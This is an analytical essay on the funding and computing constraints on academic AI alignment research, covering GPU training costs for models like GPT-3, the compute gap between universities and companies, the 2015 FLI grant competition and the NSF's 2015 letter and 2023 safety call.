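A researcher who won a public grant still had to buy or borrow computing power. Large AI models are trained on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once, and companies own far more of them than universities do. Ordinary grants were too small for alignment research before 2023 if it needed thousands of GPUs, but if it needed only a few, the lack of calls for proposals must have had other causes.

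### One grant against GPT-3

An NSF award in computer science is usually about $500,000 over three years. A researcher who spent $100,000 of that on computing could buy 50,000 GPU-hours, at $2 for an hour on one GPU.

Training GPT-3, the largest of OpenAI's language models in 2020, took 3.14 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Nvidia's A100 chip can do at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40 percent of that speed:

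operations per GPU-hour = 3.1 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 4.5 × 10^17

GPU-hours for GPT-3 = 3.14 × 10^23 / (4.5 × 10^17) ≈ 700,000

At $2 an hour this comes to $1.4 million, 14 times the computing budget and nearly three times the whole award. The 50,000 hours would almost be enough to train a smaller version of GPT-3, with 13 billion parameters (weights) instead of 175 billion.

The $2 price is a little low for rented chips. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of reserving an eight-A100 machine from Amazon for five years at about $650,000, or $1.86 per GPU-hour. Renting by the hour costs more. GPUMonger's undated price list, *GPU Details for NVIDIA A100 (20GB)*, gives Amazon's hourly rate as $4.10 per GPU, which would cut the 50,000 hours to about 24,000. In November 2026, most providers in Thunder Compute's comparison charged between $1.99 and $3.67.

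Buying chips was cheaper than renting them for a team that used them heavily. Khandelwal and colleagues price a machine with four A100s at $85,000. Running nonstop for three years, it would supply about 105,000 GPU-hours, twice as many as the same money would rent, though electricity and repairs would cost extra. Even if GPT-3 fitted in the machine's memory, training it would take 20 years.

The 40 percent assumption is about right. *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data* (2023) reports measured times for further training of Meta's LLaMA models, which mostly imply between 22 and 37 percent. Khandelwal and colleagues did better by tuning their software. They estimated from short test runs that Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, would take about 15,000 A100-hours to train, compared with 27,000 for the GPT-3 version of about that size at 40 percent.

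However, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) indicates that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the V100, an older chip than the A100. The V100's rated speed is about 40 percent of the A100's, so the same calculation gives about 1.75 million GPU-hours. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) estimates that 79 hours on 64 V100s cost between $3,751 and $12,571, or $0.74 to $2.49 per GPU-hour. At those 2019 prices, training GPT-3 would have cost between $1.3 million and $4.3 million.

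Those 79 hours were enough to train BERT, a widely adopted language model that Google released in 2018. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, cost between $12,902 and $43,008 to train. A researcher with $100,000 for computing could have trained the best-known language model of 2019 at least twice. Within about a year, that budget was no longer enough to train the best-known model. By 2022, Google had trained PaLM using eight times as many operations as GPT-3, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). At $2 per A100-hour, training PaLM would cost about $11 million, more than the NSF's first safety call offered in a year.

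### The gap between universities and companies

In 2012 a neural network trained on GPUs unexpectedly won an image-recognition contest, and AI researchers quickly adopted the method. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, used this surprise to test whether the need for GPUs changed who published AI research. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They used the conferences outside AI, where the new method mattered less, to estimate how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences without the change.

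| Group | Papers per AI conference per year, compared with the estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Large technology companies | 44 more |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | 40 more |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 5 fewer |

The design captures the effect of the whole shift to neural networks, which also raised the value of big datasets and scarce specialists. Ahmed and Wahed's evidence on computing itself is weaker, because it comes from the words that each group used in its papers. The top universities also gained almost as much as the companies, and they included Stanford, Berkeley and Oxford, where much of the academic work on alignment took place.

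The gap is much wider for the largest models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined about 650 notable models and selected the quarter that used the most computing for their time. Academic laboratories produced around 65 percent of these in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, 16 came from companies alone and one came from universities alone. In papers at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, teams with company members reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did.

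Surveys of researchers describe more ordinary work. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) reports that 62 percent of the language researchers surveyed had access to fewer than eight GPUs, and 57 percent had been unable to run some experiment for lack of computing. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85 percent had no budget to rent any. The sample was small and came through social media and word of mouth, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

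A lot of research is done on that much hardware. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, and academics led about three times as many papers as companies did. Four is probably too low, since only about one paper in six gave a number, and 46 percent of the researchers whose answers could be compared with their papers had used more GPUs than they reported. But *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) also finds a modest median, equivalent to about two A100s, in papers at leading language conferences. Teams with company members had 85 percent more capacity than others working on similar topics.

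The medians understate the problem because published papers leave out the experiments that nobody could afford. Khandelwal and colleagues give an example from computer vision. Researchers credited the success of CLIP, an OpenAI model, largely to one feature of its training, and it took three years for controlled experiments to show that the feature mattered less than they had thought. A shortage of computing power can delay this kind of checking even when it doesn't stop academics from publishing.

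At the top end, the gap between public and private computing power has kept growing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the public sector's share of AI supercomputing fell from about 60 percent in 2019 to 15 percent in 2025. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable models in 2024 and that the research group Epoch AI counted none from universities.

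### What different kinds of alignment research needed

Alignment research ranges from proofs, which need no GPUs, to experiments on the largest existing models. Much of it involves fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. The table gives a rough judgment of what an ordinary grant could support.

| Kind of work | 2018 | 2022 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
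| Theory, such as proofs about reward learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretability on small models; reward hacking in simulated worlds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning models that anyone can download | Yes, but the models could do little | Yes, on models weaker than the best | Yes, on strong models |
| Studying the inside of a leading model | Yes, for language models | Rarely, because companies kept most of them closed | Rarely, but strong downloadable models can often stand in |
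| Training a model as large as the leading ones | Yes for language models, no for some game-playing systems | No | No |

The exception for games matters because game-playing systems were among the most impressive of the time. Ahmed and Wahed cite an estimate of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. An alignment researcher in 2018 could not have built a system like that, but could use a small simulated world to show that a learning program will exploit a badly written reward.

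Fine-tuning changed more than any other kind of work. In early 2023, Meta released LLaMA, an open-weight model, meaning that researchers can obtain its parameters and run or alter it themselves. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) reports training such a model on judgments about which of two answers was better. The training took less than two hours on eight A100 GPUs, which would cost about $32 at $2 per GPU-hour.

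| Task | A100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Times a $100,000 budget covers it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train PaLM | 5,600,000 | $11.2 million | 0.01 |
| Train GPT-3 | 700,000 | $1.4 million | 0.07 |
| Train Pythia-6.9B | 15,000 | $30,000 | 3 |
| Train Pythia-1B | 1,730 | $3,460 | 29 |
| Fine-tune the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA on math problems | 37 | $75 | 1,300 |
| Train an open model on preferences, as in *AlpacaFarm* | under 16 | under $32 | over 3,000 |

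A research project takes far more computing than one run, because researchers try many settings and some runs fail. Today's largest open-weight models also need much more memory than the early LLaMA models. But a hundred runs of the larger LLaMA experiment would use less than a tenth of the computing budget.

### Closed models were a separate obstacle

Between GPT-3 in 2020 and the first strong open-weight models, researchers could often afford an alignment experiment on a leading model but weren't allowed to run it. For example, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on people's preferences, which made it much better at following instructions. The main fine-tuning run took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is 8.64 × 10^19 operations), compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3.

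On the same assumptions as before, 60 petaflop/s-days is about 11,600 A100-hours, or $23,000. The real cost would be higher, because this kind of training uses chips less efficiently and the people who judge the answers must also be paid. Still, $100,000 could have covered the computing for a run or two. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's parameters, so a university couldn't repeat the experiment on the same model without the company's help.

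Outsiders could pay to query GPT-3. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) did this to test how well models learn from a handful of examples, and its GPT-3 experiments cost $2,826.73 in total. Such access suits research on how a model behaves, but it is of little use for interpretability because the researcher sees only the answers. It also would not let anyone plant a hidden trigger in the model and then try to train it away.

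Some companies made exceptions: Besiroglu and colleagues note that academics could apply for access to GPT-3 and to OPT-175B, a model of the same size that Meta built in 2022. Computing power was still a problem with a model of that size, though a milder one. At two bytes per parameter, 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes, more than the 320 that four of the larger A100s hold. The typical academic in Khandelwal's survey could not have loaded the model, and 41 percent of respondents had no way to combine several machines. Renting eight A100s for $16 an hour would have solved this problem.

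More GPUs would therefore have removed only part of the obstacle. A public funder could also have negotiated access with the companies for its researchers. Besiroglu and colleagues later suggested that the US computing program described below should set standard terms for such access.

### Public computing programs

American researchers didn't have to pay for all their computing out of their grants. The NSF has long supported shared supercomputers, and its current program for allocating time on them, ACCESS, awards small amounts quickly and larger amounts by competition. But Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023 the country's most research-intensive universities had 71 percent of the users and about three-quarters of the computing time.

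The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) connects researchers with computers, data and models from government and from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and is becoming permanent (GovExec, 2026). The pilot supported about 900 teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run the NAIRR (Bruch, 2026).

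NAIRR's total capacity is hard to establish. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a post on a commercial site, puts it at about 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second. If that refers to the same kind of arithmetic as the A100 figure above, it equals about 12,000 A100s, or 13 for each team. A firmer guide to scale is the NSF's announcement that the company Voltage Park had promised a million hours on the newer H100 chip. An H100 trains models about twice as fast as an A100 in Khandelwal's tests, so the gift was worth roughly 40 of the $100,000 computing budgets, or enough to train GPT-3 nearly three times.

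Britain built its own machines, starting its AI Research Resource with £250 million for two supercomputers, Isambard-AI at Bristol and Dawn at Cambridge. The technology minister's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), gives Isambard-AI about 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn 1,024 Intel chips when the service opened in July 2025. A year earlier, neither machine was fully operational. A newer system, Zenith, has since replaced Dawn in the program.

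The smallest British award is easy to get. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours, to be used within three months. One staff member lightly reviews each application, and a partial lottery decides among similar ones. Successful applicants should have access about a month after applying, much sooner than the ten months that the NSF's timeline allows for a grant. Isambard-AI's chips are from the same generation as the H100, so the full award is worth roughly 20,000 A100-hours, or $40,000, which is plenty for most fine-tuning experiments.

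Larger awards range from 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours, and the largest would be enough to train GPT-3 several times. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* reserves these awards for AI in science. Its priorities include materials, nuclear fusion, medicine, engineering biology and quantum technology, but not AI safety. Besiroglu and colleagues had recommended giving priority to interpretability and safety because companies might neglect them. Even in the smaller scheme, the examples closest to safety are resistance to attack, clear explanations, bias and privacy, which also dominated trustworthy-AI programs before 2023.

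*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that a government-commissioned evaluation counted 414 projects from 43 universities. The evaluation found that capacity had been sufficient at first, but that signs of a shortage were appearing. The government plans to expand the program twentyfold by 2030.

### How much of the delay computing explains

The national AI programs in both countries came too late to affect the period before 2023, but computing power was least scarce in the first years of the delay. From 2016 to 2019, an ordinary grant could pay for theory, experiments in simulated environments, and even the training of a leading language model. The NSF issued no call for alignment research in those years, and the cost of GPUs would have been a poor reason for that.

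Scarce computing also did not keep public money out of the rest of machine learning. Among the papers on large models for which Hao and colleagues could identify a type of funder, 85 percent had government support. That figure may be too high, because few papers name their funders and public grants often require it. Still, governments were funding hundreds of projects on large models between 2022 and 2024, most of which presumably used only a handful of GPUs.

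This explanation fits 2020 to 2022 better. Some alignment problems, such as overseeing a system that outperforms its overseers, are hard to study on a model that can barely write a paragraph. Companies owned the models that made such experiments realistic, so researchers who wanted to work on them had a strong reason to join one. Many academics had already moved to industry. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors who left North American universities for large firms between 2004 and 2018, though better pay and data attracted them as well as computing power.

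Even then, the limit was the size of a single grant, not what governments could afford. The $1.4 million for GPT-3 is 7 percent of what one of the NSF's AI institutes received, although a team would also have needed engineers who could keep hundreds of GPUs working together, and few universities employed any. France helped pay for BLOOM, an open model about as large as GPT-3, through GENCI, its public body for scientific computing. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) describes the planning for BLOOM. The million GPU hours in its title equal the computing budgets of 20 ordinary grants.

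Limited computing power can help explain why universities did little alignment research on the most capable models after 2020, though restricted access to those models explains at least as much. The shortage of computing power does little to explain why funders didn't issue calls for safety research proposals, since most of the topics that Bostrom and others proposed in 2016 needed a few GPUs at most.

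## Whether safety researchers applied for public grants

Public funders may have supported little alignment research because few people applied for grants to do it. Nobody outside the agencies can count the applications, since the NSF keeps declined proposals confidential. But safety researchers have written about why they avoided public money, and a private competition in 2015 tested how many academics would apply for money offered specifically for safety research.

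### Reasons not to apply

In 2015 most people working explicitly on AI safety were at a few small organizations. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each. Of the two, only MIRI was likely to meet the NSF's eligibility rules. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy was making the field a priority in 2016. He saw little overlap between the staff of these organizations and people with much experience in mainstream AI research. The people most eager to work on alignment therefore seldom qualified for a grant.

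Some of them also distrusted universities. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a forum post, recalls that the early community preferred independent centers because it thought academia was not ready to create the field. The post argues for changing that approach, and several commenters disagreed. One wrote that academics have to publish, so they study what current systems allow and choose subproblems they can solve quickly, instead of trying to understand the core difficulties. The post's author replied that universities demand well-defined problems and concrete solutions, exactly what the field needed. Another commenter agreed that research problems that made sense to journals and NSF reviewers would be great, but said "you can't just wish that into existence".

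These are the opinions of forum commenters. The pressure to publish also comes more from university careers than from public grants, and professors with private funding feel it too. The argument better explains why some researchers stayed out of universities than why professors interested in safety would not apply for public grants.

Private money was faster, though the difference was modest in an open competition. The Future of Life Institute took just over seven months from publishing its 2015 call to paying out grants, compared with about ten months on the NSF's official timeline. Researchers who already knew a donor had a bigger advantage. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017) described how Open Philanthropy made "relationship-based grants" after long conversations with professors and students, because the funder's interests were unusual and hard to communicate.

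Fear of attention may have discouraged others from applying. Karnofsky believed that efforts to raise the profile of AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage, which might lead to premature regulation. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) describes a Stanford student group whose founder worried in 2022 about the "reputational hazards" of the field. He planned to recruit students and avoid "targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". His plan didn't concern grants, but those professors were the people at Stanford who could have led an NSF proposal.

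### Nearly 300 applicants in under six weeks

On January 22, 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited proposals for about $6 million in grants, paid for by Elon Musk. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) calls this the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) required projects to make AI more robust or beneficial, not just more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI greatly surpassed its abilities at the time.

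FLI's grant competition was easy to enter. Applicants for a project grant sent a summary of 300 to 500 words, a short budget and a CV, and did not need earlier publications on the subject. FLI then invited the best applicants to write full proposals of up to 15 pages, which outside experts reviewed and a panel ranked.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had nearly 300 applicants by its March 1 deadline and announced 37 winners on July 1, according to Kumar (2015), *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. The announced grants totaled about $7 million, including $1,186,000 that Open Philanthropy added. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later gave the total as $6.5 million, perhaps because some grants were reduced or never fully paid.

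About one in eight applicants to FLI won a grant, compared with one in four at the NSF's computing directorate. FLI was less selective than this comparison suggests, because its applicant count includes everyone who sent in a one-page summary.

The winners included established academics such as Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI; Manuela Veloso, a past president of AAAI; and Francesca Rossi, then president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. AAAI told the White House a year later that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence, but its leaders had applied for safety grants. Rossi said that FLI's program "fills a gap in the overall scenario of international funding programs".

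The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also reached people whom the NSF's rules would have excluded. FLI's *An International Request for Proposals* offered applicants a list of organizations that could administer a grant for them. AI Impacts, a small project on forecasting AI, won $49,310. According to Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, this and a smaller grant from FHI were enough to fund one part-time researcher until September 2016.

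It is harder to say how many of the 300 proposals were good. Open Philanthropy's staff read them and added their $1.2 million because they thought promising proposals would otherwise go unfunded. They were impressed overall but found "significantly fewer very strong proposals" than FLI's poll of its reviewers had led them to expect.

But FLI's terms put off some good applicants. It capped overhead at 15 percent and advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were thinking of withdrawing. Some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between the two rounds, perhaps for this reason. GiveWell also notes that deep learning was underrepresented among the winners. A public funder offering grants of the usual size might have kept more of these applicants.

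The Future of Life Institute's grants were small. According to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*, $1.5 million was for a policy research center under Bostrom and about $450,000 for four conference and education projects. That left around $5 million for the other 32 projects, an average of about $160,000 each, which is a third of a typical NSF computing award. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that many of the three-year projects had about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost.

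The competition also gives a little evidence that the choice of reviewers mattered. Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals that probably would not have reached the second round without him. Ten advanced, and four won grants. So even in a competition designed for safety research, about a tenth of the winners seem to have depended on one sympathetic expert, and NSF panels rarely had one.

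### What the winners did with the money

After 18 months, FLI credited the program with 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or attended. Open Philanthropy was more interested in whether the projects had helped the field grow. Its program officer thought four were especially likely to have done so. Nine others were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and seemed unlikely to have gone ahead without the competition. Another eight grants went to people in the effective altruism movement, which aims to do the most good, who would probably have done similar work anyway. The staff had little confidence in these judgments because they had not studied the projects in depth.

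They had also become more worried about relabeling, in which researchers describe their existing work as safety research without changing it. This could have happened with some of the 2015 projects, which were close to established subjects. Alex Aiken, for example, proposed building software that comes with a formal proof that its probability calculations are correct. Verification researchers would want such proofs whether or not anyone worried about advanced AI. In the second round, one grant in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* was for "ad hoc teamwork", a problem researchers were already studying, in which agents must cooperate without having agreed in advance how to do it.

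The 300 applicants therefore show a large supply of researchers for safety in the wide sense, but the supply was much smaller in the narrow sense. Three of the 37 projects were about learning people's preferences from their behavior, and a few others, such as MIRI's work on systems that accept correction, plainly concerned alignment.

The multi-year grants ended in August 2018, according to *Grants Timeline* (Kumar, 2016). Nobody seems to have published a follow-up of all 37 projects, but the best-known winners mostly moved on to larger private grants. Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to Bostrom's institute in 2018. By 2017 it had also made one of its biggest academic grants to Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley, for the Center for Human-Compatible AI. These researchers needed public money less after 2015.

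### An invitation from the NSF, without new money

FLI told applicants that a good project for its grants would generally be a poor candidate for NSF or DARPA funding, because FLI wanted to support work that was too speculative, long-term or unusual to be funded elsewhere. Anyone who believed this had little reason to apply to the NSF.

Eight weeks after FLI announced its winners, the NSF invited proposals on some of the same subjects. NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015), signed by James Kurose, asked for research to "ensure that intelligent systems behave as intended", including when a system learns or modifies itself after release. It listed five topics:

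- measuring how uncertain a system's performance is;
- self-diagnosis;
- ensuring good behavior after deployment;
- self-inspection and self-repair;
- changing a system's behavior when it departs from what people expect.

Dietterich's winning project would have fit this letter almost perfectly. He wanted AI systems to notice when the world had changed in ways their designers had not foreseen, then act cautiously and ask people for help.

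The letter came partly from the safety field's own efforts. Open Philanthropy understood that Hector Munoz-Avila, one of the two NSF program directors named in it, had contacted Russell in part because of an open letter FLI had organized. Russell then argued for including language like that in FLI's call. This account is second-hand, but it suggests at least one NSF officer was looking for advice on safety more than a year before the 2016 federal plan.

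The NSF said it was offering "neither a special competition nor a new program" for AI safety research. Safety proposals would compete with all the others in Robust Intelligence, its broad AI program, for money from that program's ordinary budget. Applicants had some assurance that the subject was in scope, but the same panels would review their proposals and their chances were the same as before.

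Karnofsky wrote the following year that some government funders were interested in the area but "appear to operate under heavy constraints". He did not name the funders or the constraints. The NSF letter fits this description, since the officials who wrote it could encourage applications but apparently could not set money aside. If Karnofsky was right, constraints on funders were also part of the problem. He also mentioned, as a sign of interest, that many strong academics had applied to FLI.

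No program officer seems to have published the number of alignment proposals that arrived after the letter. But the NSF referred in the letter to "growing interest" among the researchers it funded through Robust Intelligence, so its staff must have seen some demand.

### Professors who held public grants

Several professors with a clear interest in alignment won public money, usually for projects described in more conventional terms. Russell at Berkeley and Sadigh at Stanford, for example, both had NSF grants for research on robots that learn from people. Russell's colleague Anca Dragan co-wrote both alignment papers that NSF records list under the Berkeley award.

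Russell and Sadigh also won grants from FLI, which makes them counterexamples to its rule that the projects it funded would not suit the NSF. Both held public and private grants at around the same time, so private money did not always stop researchers from applying for public funding.

These professors' success is consistent with both explanations. Other alignment researchers may have been able to win grants the same way but didn't apply. Or the professors may have succeeded because they described their work as robotics, while researchers whose problems couldn't be described that way had no public funder to apply to.

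The NSF publishes its awards, so anyone could check how many American winners of the 2015 FLI competition received NSF grants between 2016 and 2022, and for what. If most received grants but none were for the subject of their FLI project, they evidently knew how to apply and either chose not to propose safety work or proposed it and were rejected. If few received any, the winners probably struggled with public funders in general.

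### What each explanation predicts

The competing explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Alignment proposals to public funders | Their success rate | Response to new money for safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too few researchers were interested or eligible | Few | About average | Few good applicants |
| Researchers were interested, but saw no call or preferred private money | Few | About average | Many applicants |
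| Review panels turned alignment work down | Many at first, then fewer as people gave up | Below average | Many applicants, some with earlier rejections |

Outsiders can check only the last column. If safety is defined broadly, FLI's competition is strong evidence against the first explanation, because hundreds of people applied at short notice for small grants. The first explanation remains plausible for alignment itself, since Open Philanthropy found only 13 projects that it clearly valued, and not all of those were about alignment.

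The result does not help much in choosing between the other two explanations, since under both, new money would draw a strong response. NSF's 2023 call for proposals is a poor test for the earlier period, because ChatGPT had by then changed the number of people who wanted to work on safety.

Two sets of unpublished records could help show whether safety researchers applied for public grants. The NSF could count past proposals that mentioned value alignment or reward hacking and report their success rate without identifying anyone. FLI asked its finalists to list all their current and pending grants, so its files should show how many had applications waiting at the NSF or DARPA in May 2015, but not earlier rejections.

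The cost to the field of this reluctance to apply can be roughly estimated. If each of the 37 winners had sent the NSF one proposal a year, and panels had funded them at the 24 percent rate for other computing applicants, they would have won about nine awards a year. At $500,000 each, those awards would have totaled $4.4 million, or two-thirds of what the whole explicit safety field spent in 2016. If just the 13 projects that Open Philanthropy liked best had applied, they would have won about three awards, worth $1.6 million. Both totals are too high, because several winners worked outside the United States or held posts that did not qualify. But even the lower amount would have mattered to such a small field, though it would have been a tiny part of the NSF's spending on AI.

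The explanations also reinforce one another. Dewey described building a research field as a problem with many chickens and eggs, because it needs professors who can take on students, students who want to study the subject, and workshops where they can meet. Calls for proposals posed a similar problem. Few professors had a reason to move into alignment without a call, and program officers had little reason to write one when so few professors worked in the field. FLI broke this circle for a while by committing money before it knew who would apply. The NSF could have done the same with a few million dollars, and its letter of August 2015 suggests some of its staff would have been willing.

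### The reluctance since 2023

Safety researchers were still discussing whether to apply to public funders after the first dedicated calls for proposals appeared. One reader suggested in a comment on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* that academics apply to traditional sources first, so that private donors would have more left for independent researchers, who had fewer options. Another pointed out that public money had long supported safety research at places like the University of York and through DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, but effective altruists had often not known or cared about it.

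SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, complained more bluntly about EU tenders on AI risk and related subjects: "We're not applying." SamuelK works in EU procurement support, and such advisers benefit when more organizations bid, but the post offered free help. In 2026, another appeal urged safety organizations and university researchers to apply for American and European grants. Its organizers offered to do most of the writing and admitted that private donors had spoiled the field with short forms and quick answers. They also worried that if safety researchers didn't apply, governments would base their idea of good safety research on whoever did.

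People who want more applications have a reason to exaggerate the shortage, and none of these appeals includes a count. Some safety organizations do compete for public money and win. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announced in February that the European Commission had chosen FAR.AI, a nonprofit, to study how to prevent people from using AI to help make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Commission chose this topic, which concerns misuse rather than alignment, before anyone could bid.

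## What set off the first dedicated calls

In 2015 the NSF invited proposals on AI systems that behave as intended, but it set no money aside for them. On February 27, 2023, it offered $20 million for research on a similar subject in its call for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. The call came 89 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but talks about the program had begun months before that release. The GRASP Lab, which won one of the grants, still mentioned ChatGPT's release when it introduced the program to its readers. In Britain, the government made its first large commitment after ChatGPT came out.

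| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January 2022 | Volunteers campaign to make AI safety a topic of another NSF program |
| About February 2022 | Talks on the NSF's safety call begin |
| July 2022 | Michael Littman becomes head of the NSF's main AI division |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| February 27, 2023 | The NSF publishes its call |
| March 13, 2023 | The British government announces a taskforce on large AI models |
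| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| March 22, 2023 | An open letter asks laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| April 24, 2023 | The British government gives the taskforce £100 million |
| May 24, 2023 | Britain's prime minister meets the heads of three AI companies |
| May 30, 2023 | Scientists and executives sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
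| June 7, 2023 | The British government announces a summit on AI safety |
| November 1–2, 2023 | The summit meets at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |

### Who wanted the American call

The starting date for the talks comes from one remark by Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety after finishing a doctorate at Berkeley, according to TIME. He told other safety researchers that the call followed "a year of negotiation". Even if he exaggerated and the talks took only four months, they began before ChatGPT was released. He did not say who first proposed the program, and neither the NSF nor its partners seem to have published an account of the talks.

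The partners gave different reasons for the program. Open Philanthropy lists its contribution under potential risks from advanced AI. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which followed a meeting of the program's grantees, identifies the catalyst as the safety of autonomous systems in control and robotics. Both could be true of a joint program. Most of the grantees came from control theory, formal methods or research on computer-controlled machinery, which may have shaped their account of its origin. But Littman and two of the four program officers responsible for the call also attended the meeting, and they could have corrected an obvious mistake.

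If the talks began in early 2022, Littman cannot have started them as division head, because he took up the post that July. *Man + Machine* (Baek, 2025) describes how Littman, while decorating his new office, asked an image generator for a globe made of paper clips and printed the result. The request was a joking test of Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI system that destroys humanity to make more paper clips. Littman clearly knew the argument for extreme risk, and he could run a safety program without taking that scenario very seriously.

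In public, he explained the program in engineering terms. He told Federal News Network that the hard problem was to build software that "remains safe even as it continues to adapt" to new data. At the conference that GovCIO Media covered, he said that civil engineers had learned from a long history of failed projects, and that this culture had not fully reached software. He also said that the NSF wanted to "respond to the moment" after ChatGPT, but he was speaking of its AI work in general. He did not explain in any of these remarks why the NSF partnered with Open Philanthropy.

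### What Open Philanthropy's $5 million did

Open Philanthropy gave the NSF $5 million to pass on to research projects, a quarter of the program's budget. The NSF listed Good Ventures as a separate partner, but that foundation pays for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, so the $5 million probably covers both. The NSF had to provide the remaining $15 million or so over two years. That was about $7.5 million a year, less than one percent of its annual spending on AI, and the agency could have paid for the whole program itself.

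The NSF could therefore have afforded the program without the donation. But the donation gave it a financial reason to choose this subject over another, since each dollar of safety research cost it 75 cents. Hendrycks called Open Philanthropy's support essential, though he had some reason to be generous with credit. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) notes that his center was one of Open Philanthropy's grantees.

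The donors had little formal power over who won, because the terms of the call had the NSF run the peer review and make the decisions. The donors could observe the review, read the proposals and the unsigned reviews, and receive the projects' annual reports. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid. Any influence the donors had on the program must have come earlier, when they settled its subject and terms.

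A roughly comparable campaign failed at about the same time. In *Action*, Murphy (2022) asked readers of an effective altruism forum in January 2022 to help make AI safety a 2023 topic of the NSF's Convergence Accelerator, which picks a few subjects at a time and funds teams from several disciplines to work on practical solutions. The NSF had asked the public for ideas by February 28. According to Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a researcher quoted in *Action*, a group's coordinated replies to an earlier request had led the NSF to choose disinformation, which brought $9 million in funding. The campaign aimed to do the same for AI safety. One commenter was encouraged that the NSF's request linked to the 2019 federal plan, which has a passage on value alignment.

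From this request, the NSF instead chose water, chemical sensing and designs inspired by biology, as it announced in *New Funding Opportunity*. Two efforts to get AI safety funded were under way at the NSF in early 2022, and only the one backed by $5 million, rather than by arguments alone, succeeded. This suggests that the money mattered, but the efforts also differed in other ways. AI safety had to compete with topics from every field at the accelerator, which belonged to a different directorate and sought research that would soon be useful. Some safety researchers also opposed the campaign because they expected the NSF to fund the wrong work.

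Open Philanthropy took a similar approach with the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, giving them $309,441 for work on machine learning in safety-critical settings. That work led to the report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). In both cases, a donor worried about advanced AI paid a respected institution to pursue the subject in terms that engineers already used. The arrangement with the NSF was public, and FedScoop's *Q&A* with Littman describes the agency's partners as "effective altruism-affiliated philanthropies".

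### What the NSF asked for

The NSF planned up to five smaller and four larger awards at each of two deadlines, May 26, 2023, and January 16, 2024. At the maximum sizes, these add up to exactly the annual budget:

5 × $0.8 million + 4 × $1.5 million = $10 million

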